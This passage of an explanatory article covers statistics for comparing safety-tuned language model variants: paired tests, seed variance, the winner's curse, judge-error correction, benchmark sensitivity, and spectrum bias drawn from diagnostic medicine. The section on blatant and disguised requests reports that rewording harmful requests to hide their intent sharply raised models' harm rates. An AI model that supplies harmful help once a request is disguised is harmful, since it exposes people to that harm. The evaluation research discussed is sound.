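Pairing can reduce the number of prompts needed much more when the rates are higher. Separating the overall rates of 22.0% and 18.5% takes about 2,070 prompts under the unpaired formula, but only about 220 in the best paired case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller. However, the two Mistral variants are far from the best case. Each did better in three of the six categories, and those gaps alone imply that they differed on at least 104 of 1,200 pairs of answers. With that much disagreement in both directions, a team would need about 550 prompts at one answer each. Collecting five answers per prompt would reduce that number somewhat, but the test had only 240 prompts.

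Del Pinal and colleagues treated all 1,200 answers per variant as independent, which makes the overall gap significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. In an unpaired test, a ρ of just 0.05 makes it non-significant. Four variants also make six pairs, and the more pairs a team compares, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. Holm's correction, which *evalci* includes, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. On the published counts, the comparison of Virtuous with Consequentialist has the fifth-smallest p-value and misses its threshold of 0.025. A paired test might still find the gap significant, but Del Pinal and colleagues released scripts for regenerating the answers, not the answers themselves.

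### The luck of one answer and one training run

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much results vary when nothing of substance has changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets from which earlier researchers had removed any safety questions. They repeated each run with five seeds, which fix the run's random choices, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With extra runs in which Llama learned from its own answers, this made 150 checkpoints, which they tested on the 440 unsafe prompts of SORRY-Bench.

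In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings produced a harm rate of 73% with one random seed and 82% with another. Results also varied across repeated tests of a single checkpoint, generally more after fine-tuning than before. When one model was given the same request for abuse of Asian students twice, it scolded the user the first time and wrote the abuse the second time. Raising the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) from 0 to 0.7 always increased Llama's average harm rate, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one training run might have concluded the opposite.

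Whether the seed matters depends on what the team wants to claim. If a team is about to ship a particular checkpoint, its seed is already fixed, and it only needs enough prompts and answers from that checkpoint. A team that wants to claim that one code of conduct trains safer models than another, or that plans to retrain on a newer base model, has to repeat the training. The nine-point spread is more than twice the overall gap between the two leading harassment-tuned Mistral variants, each trained only once. That comparison is rough, since Fraser and colleagues were weakening safety with harmless data, and the results of safety tuning may vary less between seeds.

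A team should test at the temperature its users will get and take several answers per prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of inconsistent refusals, testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The average rate at which a model flipped between refusing and complying was 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get cleaner scores. A model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt 60% of the time at normal settings might give one every time at temperature 0. Randomness that repetition would have averaged out then becomes a difference between prompts, which only more prompts can average out. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variance between prompts.

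### Why the winner looks better than it is

If ten variants all have a true harm rate of 5% and each is tested on 200 prompts, each observed rate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, (coincidentally also) 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The variant with the lowest observed rate will therefore appear to have a harm rate of about 5 − 1.54 × 1.54, or 2.6%. An exact binomial calculation gives 2.8%.

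Each of the ten measurements is unbiased, but choosing the variant with the best score introduces bias, because a variant that was lucky is more likely to win. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is milder when the variants answer the same prompts, since an easy set of prompts improves all their scores alike. If the ten scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner would appear to score 3.3%.

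The winner's curse can also make target and overall results disagree. When a team picks the variant with the best target score, that score is partly due to luck on the target prompts. The luck does not carry over to the other categories, so the chosen variant looks excellent on the target and ordinary elsewhere, even if it is no different from the rest.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on the whole, so this figure overstates the problem for published scores. On all of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the leaders' scores were inflated by 0.9 points, which is still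 larger than 7 of the 13 improvements in the top score during 2025.

The remedy is to retest the winner on held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing it. Any luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to these prompts, so the new score has no selection bias. The team should retest the runner-up on the same prompts, because the decision depends on the gap between them. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a strict version for checkpoints from one training run, in which the researchers fixed their choices before looking at any independent test results. It also points out that choosing a checkpoint by its agreement with the others uses information from the prompts even without labels, so those prompts are no longer held out.

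Skipping this step can change which model a team ships. According to *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), reporting the winner's score on the same data used to select it can make a near tie or a slight regression look like a gain. The paper also finds that the result of a single split depends on how the prompts are divided, so a team with too few prompts for a separate test should average over many splits.

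Xu and colleagues also offer a correction that needs no new prompts. They repeatedly draw a random sample of the tasks, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full set. After rescaling for the sample size, they subtract the average excess. This cut the error in the split-half test from 2.38 points to 0.73. A larger test also reduces the inflation, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts. In the ten-variant example, bringing the expected inflation below one point would take about 1,125 prompts per variant.

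### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All of these calculations treat the judge's labels as correct. A judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of its own, with harmful answers as the cases it should catch. If the true harm rate is θ, harmful labels come from two sources, harmful answers that the judge catches and safe answers that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

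Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers whose correct labels are known. The example below applies the correction to a hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

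| Observed harm rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% |
| 4% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 0% |
| 1% | −2.3% |

When the observed harmful rate is 4%, about three-quarters of the harmful labels are false alarms. At 3%, all of them could be, and below that the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. Both harassment rates from the Mistral study, 1.0% and 2.9%, are below 3%, so with a judge like this one, neither would be evidence of any harmful answers.

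The invented figures are realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model that judged whether two review comments made a similar point had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. They estimated specificity from 94 pairs, of which the model judged 91 correctly. The 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99%, so an observed rate of 4% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to 3.4%. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by redrawing both error rates at random in each round of their confidence-interval calculation. With fewer labels, the correction can fail. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

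When harmful answers are rare, the corrected rate depends far more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity. At a true rate of about 1%, a one-point error in the invented judge's specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 1.1 points, while the same error in sensitivity shifts it by about 0.01 points. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same asymmetry in a radiology simulation. One patient in ten had the disease, and the labeller caught every case but had a specificity of 90%. Measured against those labels, a flawless diagnostic model appeared to catch only 53% of cases. A team with a limited budget for human labelling should therefore spend much of it on safe answers, to see how often the judge flags them.

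Correcting a judge's results can fail when the judge misses most harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated check on transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of defects. In one batch, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check flagged none and the correction could not recover any. If a judge's measured harm rate is zero, people need to read some of the answers.

### How a judge can reverse the order

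The correction can change the order of the two variants only if the judge's error rates differ between them. If the rates are the same, the correction just divides the gap between the variants by a positive number. In this invented example, the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers from either variant but wrongly flags a larger share of variant A's safe answers than of variant B's.

| | True harm rate | Judge's specificity | Observed harm rate |
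|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 3.0% | 97.0% | 5.6% |
| Variant B | 5.0% | 99.5% | 5.0% |

Variant A is safer but looks worse. Something similar could happen when variants refuse in different styles. For example, a judge might mistake a Consequentialist refusal for useful information because it explains how an act causes damage, and make that mistake less often with a Deontological refusal that appeals to dignity.

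Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for the distortion. The judge's bias on one variant is

b = (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) × θ

and the error in the measured gap is the bias on one variant minus the bias on the other. Crayton tested how often six models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right) of 0.916. Its false-alarm rate, however, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the follow-up prompt. One apparent difference of 9.3 points between two prompts shrank to 2.3 when a second model relabelled the same answers. That second model is not ground truth, and with only 48 answers per prompt the range of false-alarm rates could be partly chance.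 When Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to another comparison, using those 48 answers per prompt, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports real data in which a judge reversed the ranking of two small models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

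On mathematics questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other and the judge's error rates looked more alike, but the judge still reported a significant gap. When models are this close, the judge's result can therefore be wrong even if the checks on the judge look fine. Fiedler got the most reliable results from PPI++, a method that starts from the human-labelled average for each model and adjusts it using the judge's labels on the remaining answers. PPI++ needs human labels for every model, and in biology it got the direction of the gap right but made it about three times too large. Sibling variants write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, so a judge's errors should differ less between them, but a team can confirm that only by labelling some answers from each.

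### Swapping the judge and the prompts

An easier check is to change the judge and see whether the models stay in the same order. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell did this with five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from major AI providers' usage policies: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model with its rubric and scale), then paired every prompt set with every scorer, for 25 combinations. The 13 open models included four standard ones, three "abliterated" ones with refusals removed, and six popular fine-tunes. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that answer, so differences between scorers could not come from sampling.

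The scorers had very different standards. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer labelled 97.4% of answers to its own prompts unsafe, while the other four labelled about 12% to 45% of the same answers unsafe. The researchers left it out of the later comparisons because it barely distinguished between models. A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when only the scorer changed, compared with 0.099 when only the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat as suggestive rather than conclusive. Strict rubrics gave steadier results. JailbreakBench's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, varied by 0.056 across prompt sets, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's, which also rates how convincing an answer is.

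The rankings matter more than the rates for choosing a variant, because a scorer that is harsher on every model raises all the rates without changing the order. The middle of the ranking was unstable, but Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe.

Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For each category, the researchers calculated how well its model rankings correlated across benchmarks, and how well they correlated with the rankings for other categories in the same benchmark. If a category means the same thing in every benchmark, the first correlation should be higher.

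| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly, and the category containing harassment failed badly. A team targeting harassment could therefore get a different top model by switching to another harassment test. The researchers matched categories by name, so some of the disagreement may come from prompts that cover different things under the same label.

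Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' answers to all 400 HarmBench requests, changing only the judge's instructions. The twelve versions of the instructions shared one definition of harm. They differed in structure (assessing an answer claim by claim or as a whole) and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, and each combination came in three wordings. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the twelve versions. Rewording alone, with the same structure and persona, moved it by up to 20.1 points.

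Here too, the rankings were stable at the extremes but not in the middle. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording in 83.6% of random resamples of the requests, while DeepSeek V3 stayed the least safe. Much of the swing came from copyright requests, where the harm rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in the other categories. The Mistral study left copyright out, so 5.4 points is the better guide to how far its results might shift. That is still larger than the 3.5-point gap between its two leading harassment-tuned variants, although some of any such shift would affect both variants equally and cancel out.

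Zhang's harassment results did not change with the wording, but Sonnet classified none of the six models' answers to harassment requests as harmful, so there were no harmful answers on which the wordings could differ. The result therefore need not contradict the crossed study, and it doesn't show that wording is unimportant for variants that sometimes fail on harassment. Zhang also had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording is right.

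### When to call two variants tied

A team should treat two variants as tied on a measure unless their order passes three tests:

1. On held-out prompts, a 95% confidence interval for the paired difference excludes zero. The calculation treats all answers to one prompt as a unit and corrects for every pair on the shortlist.
2. The order stays the same with a second judge model and with a reworded rubric.
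3. The order stays the same when people label a matched sample of answers from both variants.

For a long shortlist, models can be sorted into tiers using a method from Xu and colleagues. They resample the tasks many times, find the range of ranks each model occupies in the middle 80% of resamples, and group neighbouring models whose ranges all have at least one rank in common. On SWE-bench Verified, this method put 13 of 173 models in the top tier.

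A tie in this sense means that the test has not found a difference in safety between the variants, though one may still exist. A tie after 21 prompts mostly reflects how small the test is, and the team may want to test more prompts. After 2,000 prompts, a tie is good evidence that any difference is small.

By this rule, the Virtuous and Consequentialist variants tuned on harassment are tied on harassment and, on the published figures, overall. But the gap between the harassment-tuned Virtuous variant and its broadly tuned counterpart (22.0% against 4.4%) is nearly six standard errors wide, even if each of the 240 prompts counts only once. Neither sampling noise nor picking a variant that scored well by chance can plausibly explain this gap, though it would still have to pass the two tests of the judge.

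## Checking that the test prompts resemble real use

A gap that passes the checks for noise and judge error is a real difference in how two variants answer the test prompts. But users will send different prompts. If those are harder, and the variant that did better on the test handles hard prompts much worse than the other, it may give harmful answers more often after release.

### Why easy cases inflate accuracy

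Medicine had this problem with diagnostic tests that looked excellent in early studies but proved worthless in practice. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) reviewed a series of such studies and found that many had covered too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can give a test "falsely high values". One example was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, which doctors had hoped would reveal cancer.

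The risk is greatest in case-control studies, where researchers recruit people with and without the disease from different places. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the two groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". This inflates estimates of sensitivity, because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and of specificity, because healthy volunteers rarely have other illnesses that could cause a false positive.

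*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's accuracy can differ between populations. Doctors diagnose diabetes when blood sugar is above a threshold, and every measurement has some error. Someone far above the threshold will test positive anyway, but someone just above it may well test negative. Accuracy therefore depends on how many people are near the threshold. In the paper's simulation, 20% of people had the disease in each of two populations. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% in the population with many borderline people, compared with 98% and 99% in the one with few.

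To measure the size of the problem in published research, Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies that evaluated 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of accuracy:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 36, which is 80/20 times 90/10. Studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group reported ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinic patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If that inflation were entirely in sensitivity, a test that really catches 80% of cases would appear to catch 92%. Some of the threefold gap may come from other differences between the studies. In 2013, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence that case-control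 designs and disease severity change accuracy estimates, generally affecting sensitivity more than specificity. In safety testing, the harm rate is 100% minus sensitivity, so inflated sensitivity would make a model look safer than it is.

### A true difference or a wrong estimate

A test can be more accurate in one group of people than in another. This is called a spectrum effect, and each accuracy figure is correct for its own group. Spectrum bias arises when someone uses one group's figure to estimate the other's.

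Pap smears screen for cervical cancer and its precursors. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed smears from 1,781 women in France. Some came for routine screening, and others came to a referral clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear.

| Setting | Women | Had the disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
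|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |

The clinic's smears detected more of the disease but also gave far more false positives, probably because women there often had unusual cells even without the disease. Part of the gap arose because the readers knew each woman's history. When pathologists read the smears without it, sensitivity was 75% in screening and 89% in the clinic.

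A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Among screened women, 70 had the disease and 1,250 did not. If we multiply those odds by 12.3, a woman with a positive smear has about a 41% chance of having the disease. A doctor who used the clinic's ratio would put her chance at 12%.

Elie and Coste reserve the term "spectrum bias" for cases in which the likelihood ratios differ between groups and so change the probability of disease. In their main analysis, a woman's age affected sensitivity and specificity but not the likelihood ratios, so they called this a spectrum effect, not spectrum bias. Their definition requires both false-positive and false-negative rates, so a team that has measured only harm rates can't apply it. That team can still use the broader definition, which counts a wrong estimate for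 the intended population as spectrum bias.

Spectrum bias can also change which of two tests looks better. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, compared Covid antibody tests on 856 blood samples from residents of a German county. They then removed the 241 samples with borderline antibody levels, to imitate the clear-cut samples on which manufacturers had first validated such tests. Sensitivity rose for every test:

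| Antibody test | All samples | Clear-cut samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| In-house IgG test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

The spike test outperforms the nucleoprotein test, by 3.3 points, only when the borderline samples are included. On the clear-cut samples alone, the nucleoprotein test scores higher, though the confidence intervals overlap and the reversal may be chance. A laboratory that had only clear-cut samples would therefore have had no reason to prefer the spike test.

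### Blatant and disguised requests

In a safety test, a request that names the harm in plain words is like the very sick patient, and a plainly innocent request, such as one for a soup recipe, is like the very healthy one. Almost any safety-tuned model handles both. Most of the errors that matter in use come from requests between these extremes, either harmful ones that hide their purpose or harmless ones that look risky, which can reveal over-refusal.

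Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly incriminating phrases, which people hiding a harmful purpose would seldom use. Rewording HarmBench requests to drop such language but keep the harmful purpose raised the average harm rate of ten models from 10.6% to 79.1%. The models' ranking changed too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had tied for the lowest rate on the original requests, at 0.5%, but had the two highest on the reworded ones, at 89.0% and 83.0%.

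These rates are probably much higher than ordinary disguised requests would produce, because the rewording was meant to avoid refusals. Golchin and Wetter also judged realism from the wording of the test sets, without comparing them with what people actually send. The change in order is still a serious warning for anyone choosing between models using only blatant requests.

The test sets also contain near-copies of the same requests. At one similarity threshold, 16% of HarmBench requests had a near-copy, compared with 3.5% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. Near-copies make a test set less informative than its size suggests, just as repeated answers to one prompt do.

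No published research seems to compare harm benchmarks directly with logs of real conversations. The nearest substitute is *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), which used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to score how closely test prompts resembled real deployment. The probe rated 14.8% of the prompts as deployment-like. Rewriting them to look more realistic raised the share to 26.4%, while random rewording left it at 15.1%. Even after the realistic rewriting, most prompts still looked like tests by this measure, but the shares depend on where the researchers set the probe's cut-off. The probe also doesn't measure what users actually send, so a team needs its own logs to compare its test prompts with real use.

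Target and broad test sets can differ in form as well as topic. A team might take its target prompts from a collection of short, direct requests and its broad prompts from a collection of disguised ones. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), direct requests from HarmBench average 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), and disguised requests from WildJailbreak average 142. If one variant does better on the direct requests and another on the disguised ones, the variants may differ in how they handle long, disguised requests rather than particular topics.

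Both measures in the Mistral study came from HarmBench, so this problem should be smaller there, though it may still exist. Even the unguarded starting model had a lower harm rate on harassment requests than on chemical and biological ones, so the harassment requests may have been somewhat easier to refuse. The published rates are not broken down by difficulty, and readers cannot tell from them whether the topic or the wording made the difference.

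### How the mix decides the winner

In this invented example, two model variants respond to blatant and disguised harmful requests. The last two columns give each variant's overall harm rate under two different mixes of these requests.

| | Blatant | Disguised | Overall, 10% disguised | Overall, 50% disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| Variant B | 4% | 10% | 4.6% | 7.0% |

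If m is the share of harmful requests that are disguised, the overall harm rates in percent are

A: 1 × (1 − m) + 20m = 1 + 19m

B: 4 × (1 − m) + 10m = 4 + 6m

They are equal when 13m = 3, so m is about 23%. Variant A is safer below that share and variant B above it.

Suppose that 10% of the requests in the team's harassment set are disguised, compared with 50% in its broad set. Variant A handles blatant requests better and variant B handles disguised ones better, whatever the type of harm, so A wins on harassment and B wins overall. The team would see a conflict between categories and might look for its cause in the training data, even though the two sets differ only in difficulty. Comparing the variants separately on blatant and disguised requests would expose the mistake, because each variant would win on the same kind of request in both sets.

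The mix of prompts affects the choice only if the variants' ranking differs between groups of prompts. If one variant has the lower harm rate on both blatant and disguised requests, it has the lower rate under every mix of the two, so the team does not need to know the mix.

The 23% figure is an estimate. If the rates in the example came from 200 independent prompts of each kind, with separate prompts for each variant, the results would not show which variant was safer when disguised prompts made up anywhere from 0% to about 54% of the mix. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, that range would shrink to between 14% and 34%.

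### Dividing the prompts and weighting them

To find such reversals, a team sorts its test prompts into groups, or strata, before looking at any answers. Sorting them afterwards is circular, because people tend to call a prompt disguised once they have seen a model fail on it. The obvious features to sort by are:

- difficulty (blatant, disguised or ambiguous);
- phrasing, such as a question, an instruction or a piece of fiction;
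- language;
- the number of turns in the conversation.

Each feature can affect the results on its own. A variant tuned on single-message English requests may do well on those but badly on a request in Hindi, or on one that a user builds up over six messages.

With three levels for each feature there are 81 combinations, and a test of 240 prompts would have about three in each. Mulherin and Miller, who proposed the name "spectrum effect" in 2002, recommend separate estimates for each stratum but point out that sample size limits how far this can go. A team can start by reporting results for each feature on its own. It can then fit a regression, as Elie and Coste did for the Pap smear. Smoking, European origin and education had all seemed to affect the smear's accuracy, but only through their links with age, setting and infection with human papillomavirus. For two variants and one feature,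 the regression is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β × variant + γ × disguised + δ × (variant × disguised)

where p is the chance of a harmful answer, "variant" is 0 for A and 1 for B, and "disguised" is 0 or 1. If δ is zero, the same variant is safer on both kinds of prompt. In the invented example, disguise multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 25 for variant A and by 2.7 for variant B, so δ is far from zero. Several answers to the same prompt still have to count as one cluster.

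The overall harm rate for real use is then a weighted average

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

where each h is the harm rate in one stratum and each w is that stratum's expected share of harmful requests in use. (Weights for different categories of harm raise separate questions, because some harms are worse than others.)

Einhauser and colleagues used the same idea to describe a whole population from a deliberately unbalanced sample. Of 4,185 residents, 432 had tested positive on at least one antibody test. The researchers ran the expensive reference test on 430 of these and 426 of the rest. They then weighted each person in inverse proportion to their chance of being selected, so each selected resident from the negative group represented about nine residents.

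A developer can estimate its case mix from logs in a similar way. It shouldn't rely only on conversations that its safety filter has flagged, because a filter catches blatant requests most easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers confirm that 600 of these are harmful, and 30 of the 600, or 5%, are disguised. They also read a random 3,000 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations and find 6 harmful requests, all disguised. Scaled up to all 99,000, that is an estimated 198 more disguised requests. Disguised requests then make up 228 of 798 harmful requests, or 29%. The developer would have chosen variant A from the flagged conversations alone, but the fuller estimate favours variant B.

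Weighting cannot make up for having too few prompts of one kind. If only 24 of 240 test prompts are disguised and the team weights them up to half of the total, the result is only about as precise as one from 86 evenly weighted prompts. It is better to write plenty of disguised prompts, even if they are rare in real use, and weight them down afterwards.

The judge may also be less reliable on the harder strata. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* compared five benchmarks in a crossed design and found that judges disagreed most about borderline material, such as explanations of how data breaches expose private information, or refusals that go on to discuss the topic. Judges disagreed nearly twice as much on prompts from HarmEval, whose makers selected for toxic wording, as on prompts from StrongREJECT, whose makers selected for specific, answerable requests. A judge's error rate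 on answers to blatant prompts may therefore be wrong for answers to disguised ones, a problem called spectrum bias. The human-labelled sample should include answers from every stratum.

Blatantly harmful prompts are still useful for early screening, because a variant that often answers them isn't worth testing further. But refusing them is only weak evidence of how a variant will handle other prompts. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, similarly argue that restricted groups of patients can help in the first investigation of a diagnostic test, but that an overall evaluation should closely imitate a study of ordinary patients.

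### When the future mix is unknown

Nobody knows what users will send next year, and people who want harmful answers change their approach when it fails, so weighting results by an expected mix can make a guess look precise. At the invented log estimate of 29% disguised, the harm rates are 6.4% for variant A and 5.7% for variant B, which makes B look clearly safer. But that estimate depends on 6 harmful requests that reviewers happened to find, and its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 45%. Over that range, A's harm rate runs from 3.9% to 9.5% and B's from 4.9% to 6.7%, so either variant could be the safer one.

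The objection is right about single figures, but an unweighted average also relies on a guess, because it assumes the mix of prompts that the test's makers collected. A team can instead publish the rate in each stratum, the mix at which the models' order changes, and the range of mixes it considers plausible. It then needs to know only whether the real share is above or below 23%, which is much easier than knowing the share itself, though in this example the logs aren't enough to tell even that.

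With more than two strata, the team only needs to compare the variants at the limits of the plausible range of mixes. The gap between two variants is a weighted sum of their gaps in each stratum, so it is largest and smallest at those limits. If the same variant wins at all of them, it also wins at every mix in between.

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) applied a broader check to tests of ability, drawing 100,000 random sets of weights for the prompts in each benchmark. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models changed places in about half of the draws. On a set of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, reversals happened in less than 0.01% of draws. Some rankings therefore hardly depend on the mix of prompts, and a team can check with little effort whether its own is one of them. Random weights include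 mixes that nobody would expect in use, so a reversal under one of those is less worrying than a reversal under a plausible mix.

Adaptation by attackers is harder to deal with. Users can rephrase a request after a refusal, so the medical comparison no longer holds, since a tumour does not change its appearance after a clear scan. The mix of requests in a developer's logs depends partly on what the current model refuses, and a new variant that refuses more blatant requests may receive more disguised ones. A determined person will also keep using whatever form of request works, so the harm rate in a variant's worst stratum is a better guide to the risk from such people than any average. In the invented example, that rate is 20% for A and 10% for B, which favours B even if disguised requests are rare today.

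The rates within each stratum can also go out of date. Weighting changes how much disguised requests count, but the weighted result is still only reliable if future disguises are about as hard to recognise as those in the test. A developer has to keep sampling conversations after release and add new strata when people find new ways of asking.

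## Combining many harm categories into one figure

Category weights depend on how bad each kind of harm is as well as how often each kind of request occurs, which is the only thing difficulty weights depend on. Someone also has to decide which categories to include. Doctors face similar decisions with tests that screen for many diseases at once.

### Which cancers count

Tumours shed DNA fragments into the blood, and these carry chemical marks that differ from those on healthy DNA. *Transforming the landscape of early cancer detection using blood tests* (Liu, 2021) describes a test that uses these marks to look for more than 50 kinds of cancer. In a validation sample, the test correctly cleared 99.3% of people without cancer. Using the same cut-off throughout, it detected 54.9% of all cancers, but 76.4% of cancers among 12 kinds that give a strong signal, including lung, pancreatic and ovarian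 cancer.

A developer could therefore raise the test's sensitivity by leaving out the cancers it detects badly. Suppose, with an invented split, that 1,000 people have cancer and half of them have a strong-signal kind. The test finds 76% of those 500 cancers and 34% of the other 500, or 550 in all, for a sensitivity of 55%. If the developer stops looking for the other kinds, the sensitivity rises to 76%, but the test finds only 380 cancers. Liu calls such an increase artificial and argues that a test with moderate sensitivity for nearly every cancer would find the most cases.

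A language model's overall harm rate also depends on which categories the test includes. The overall rates from Del Pinal and colleagues would have been higher if the test had kept HarmBench's copyright requests. The researchers suggest that their variants did badly on these because the training requests included few good examples about copyright. Whether the omission affects the choice between variants depends on how much they differ on copyright, which the published results don't cover. A variant that reproduces copyrighted text will still do so after release, even if the test left copyright out.

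### How false alarms add up

Each extra disease that a clinic screens for is another chance to alarm a healthy person. If k independent checks each wrongly flag a share f of healthy people, the share who get at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If ten independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of healthy people at least once. The total is lower if the checks tend to flag the same people, and would be only 1% if they always did. It can't exceed 10%. To keep the total at 1%, each of ten independent checks could flag only about 0.1% of healthy people, and a cut-off that strict would miss more sick people.

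Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs*, modelled adding either ten single-cancer blood tests or one test for all ten cancers to a year of usual screening for 100,000 Americans aged 50 to 79. They assumed that each single-cancer test would catch 87% of cases of its target cancer and wrongly flag 11% of people without that cancer, much as mammography does. The multi-cancer test caught 63% and wrongly flagged 0.5%.

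| | Ten single-cancer tests | One multi-cancer test |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 473 | 412 | 298 |
| Investigations of people without cancer | 93,289 | 497 |
| People investigated without having cancer | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 0.44% | 37.5% |
| Cost for the year | $329 million | $98 million |

The 62% follows from the formula. Women take all ten tests, so 69% of them (1 − 0.89¹⁰) get at least one false alarm. Men take seven, so 56% of them do. The ten separate tests find 114 more cancers, with about 814 extra investigations of cancer-free people for each additional cancer found.

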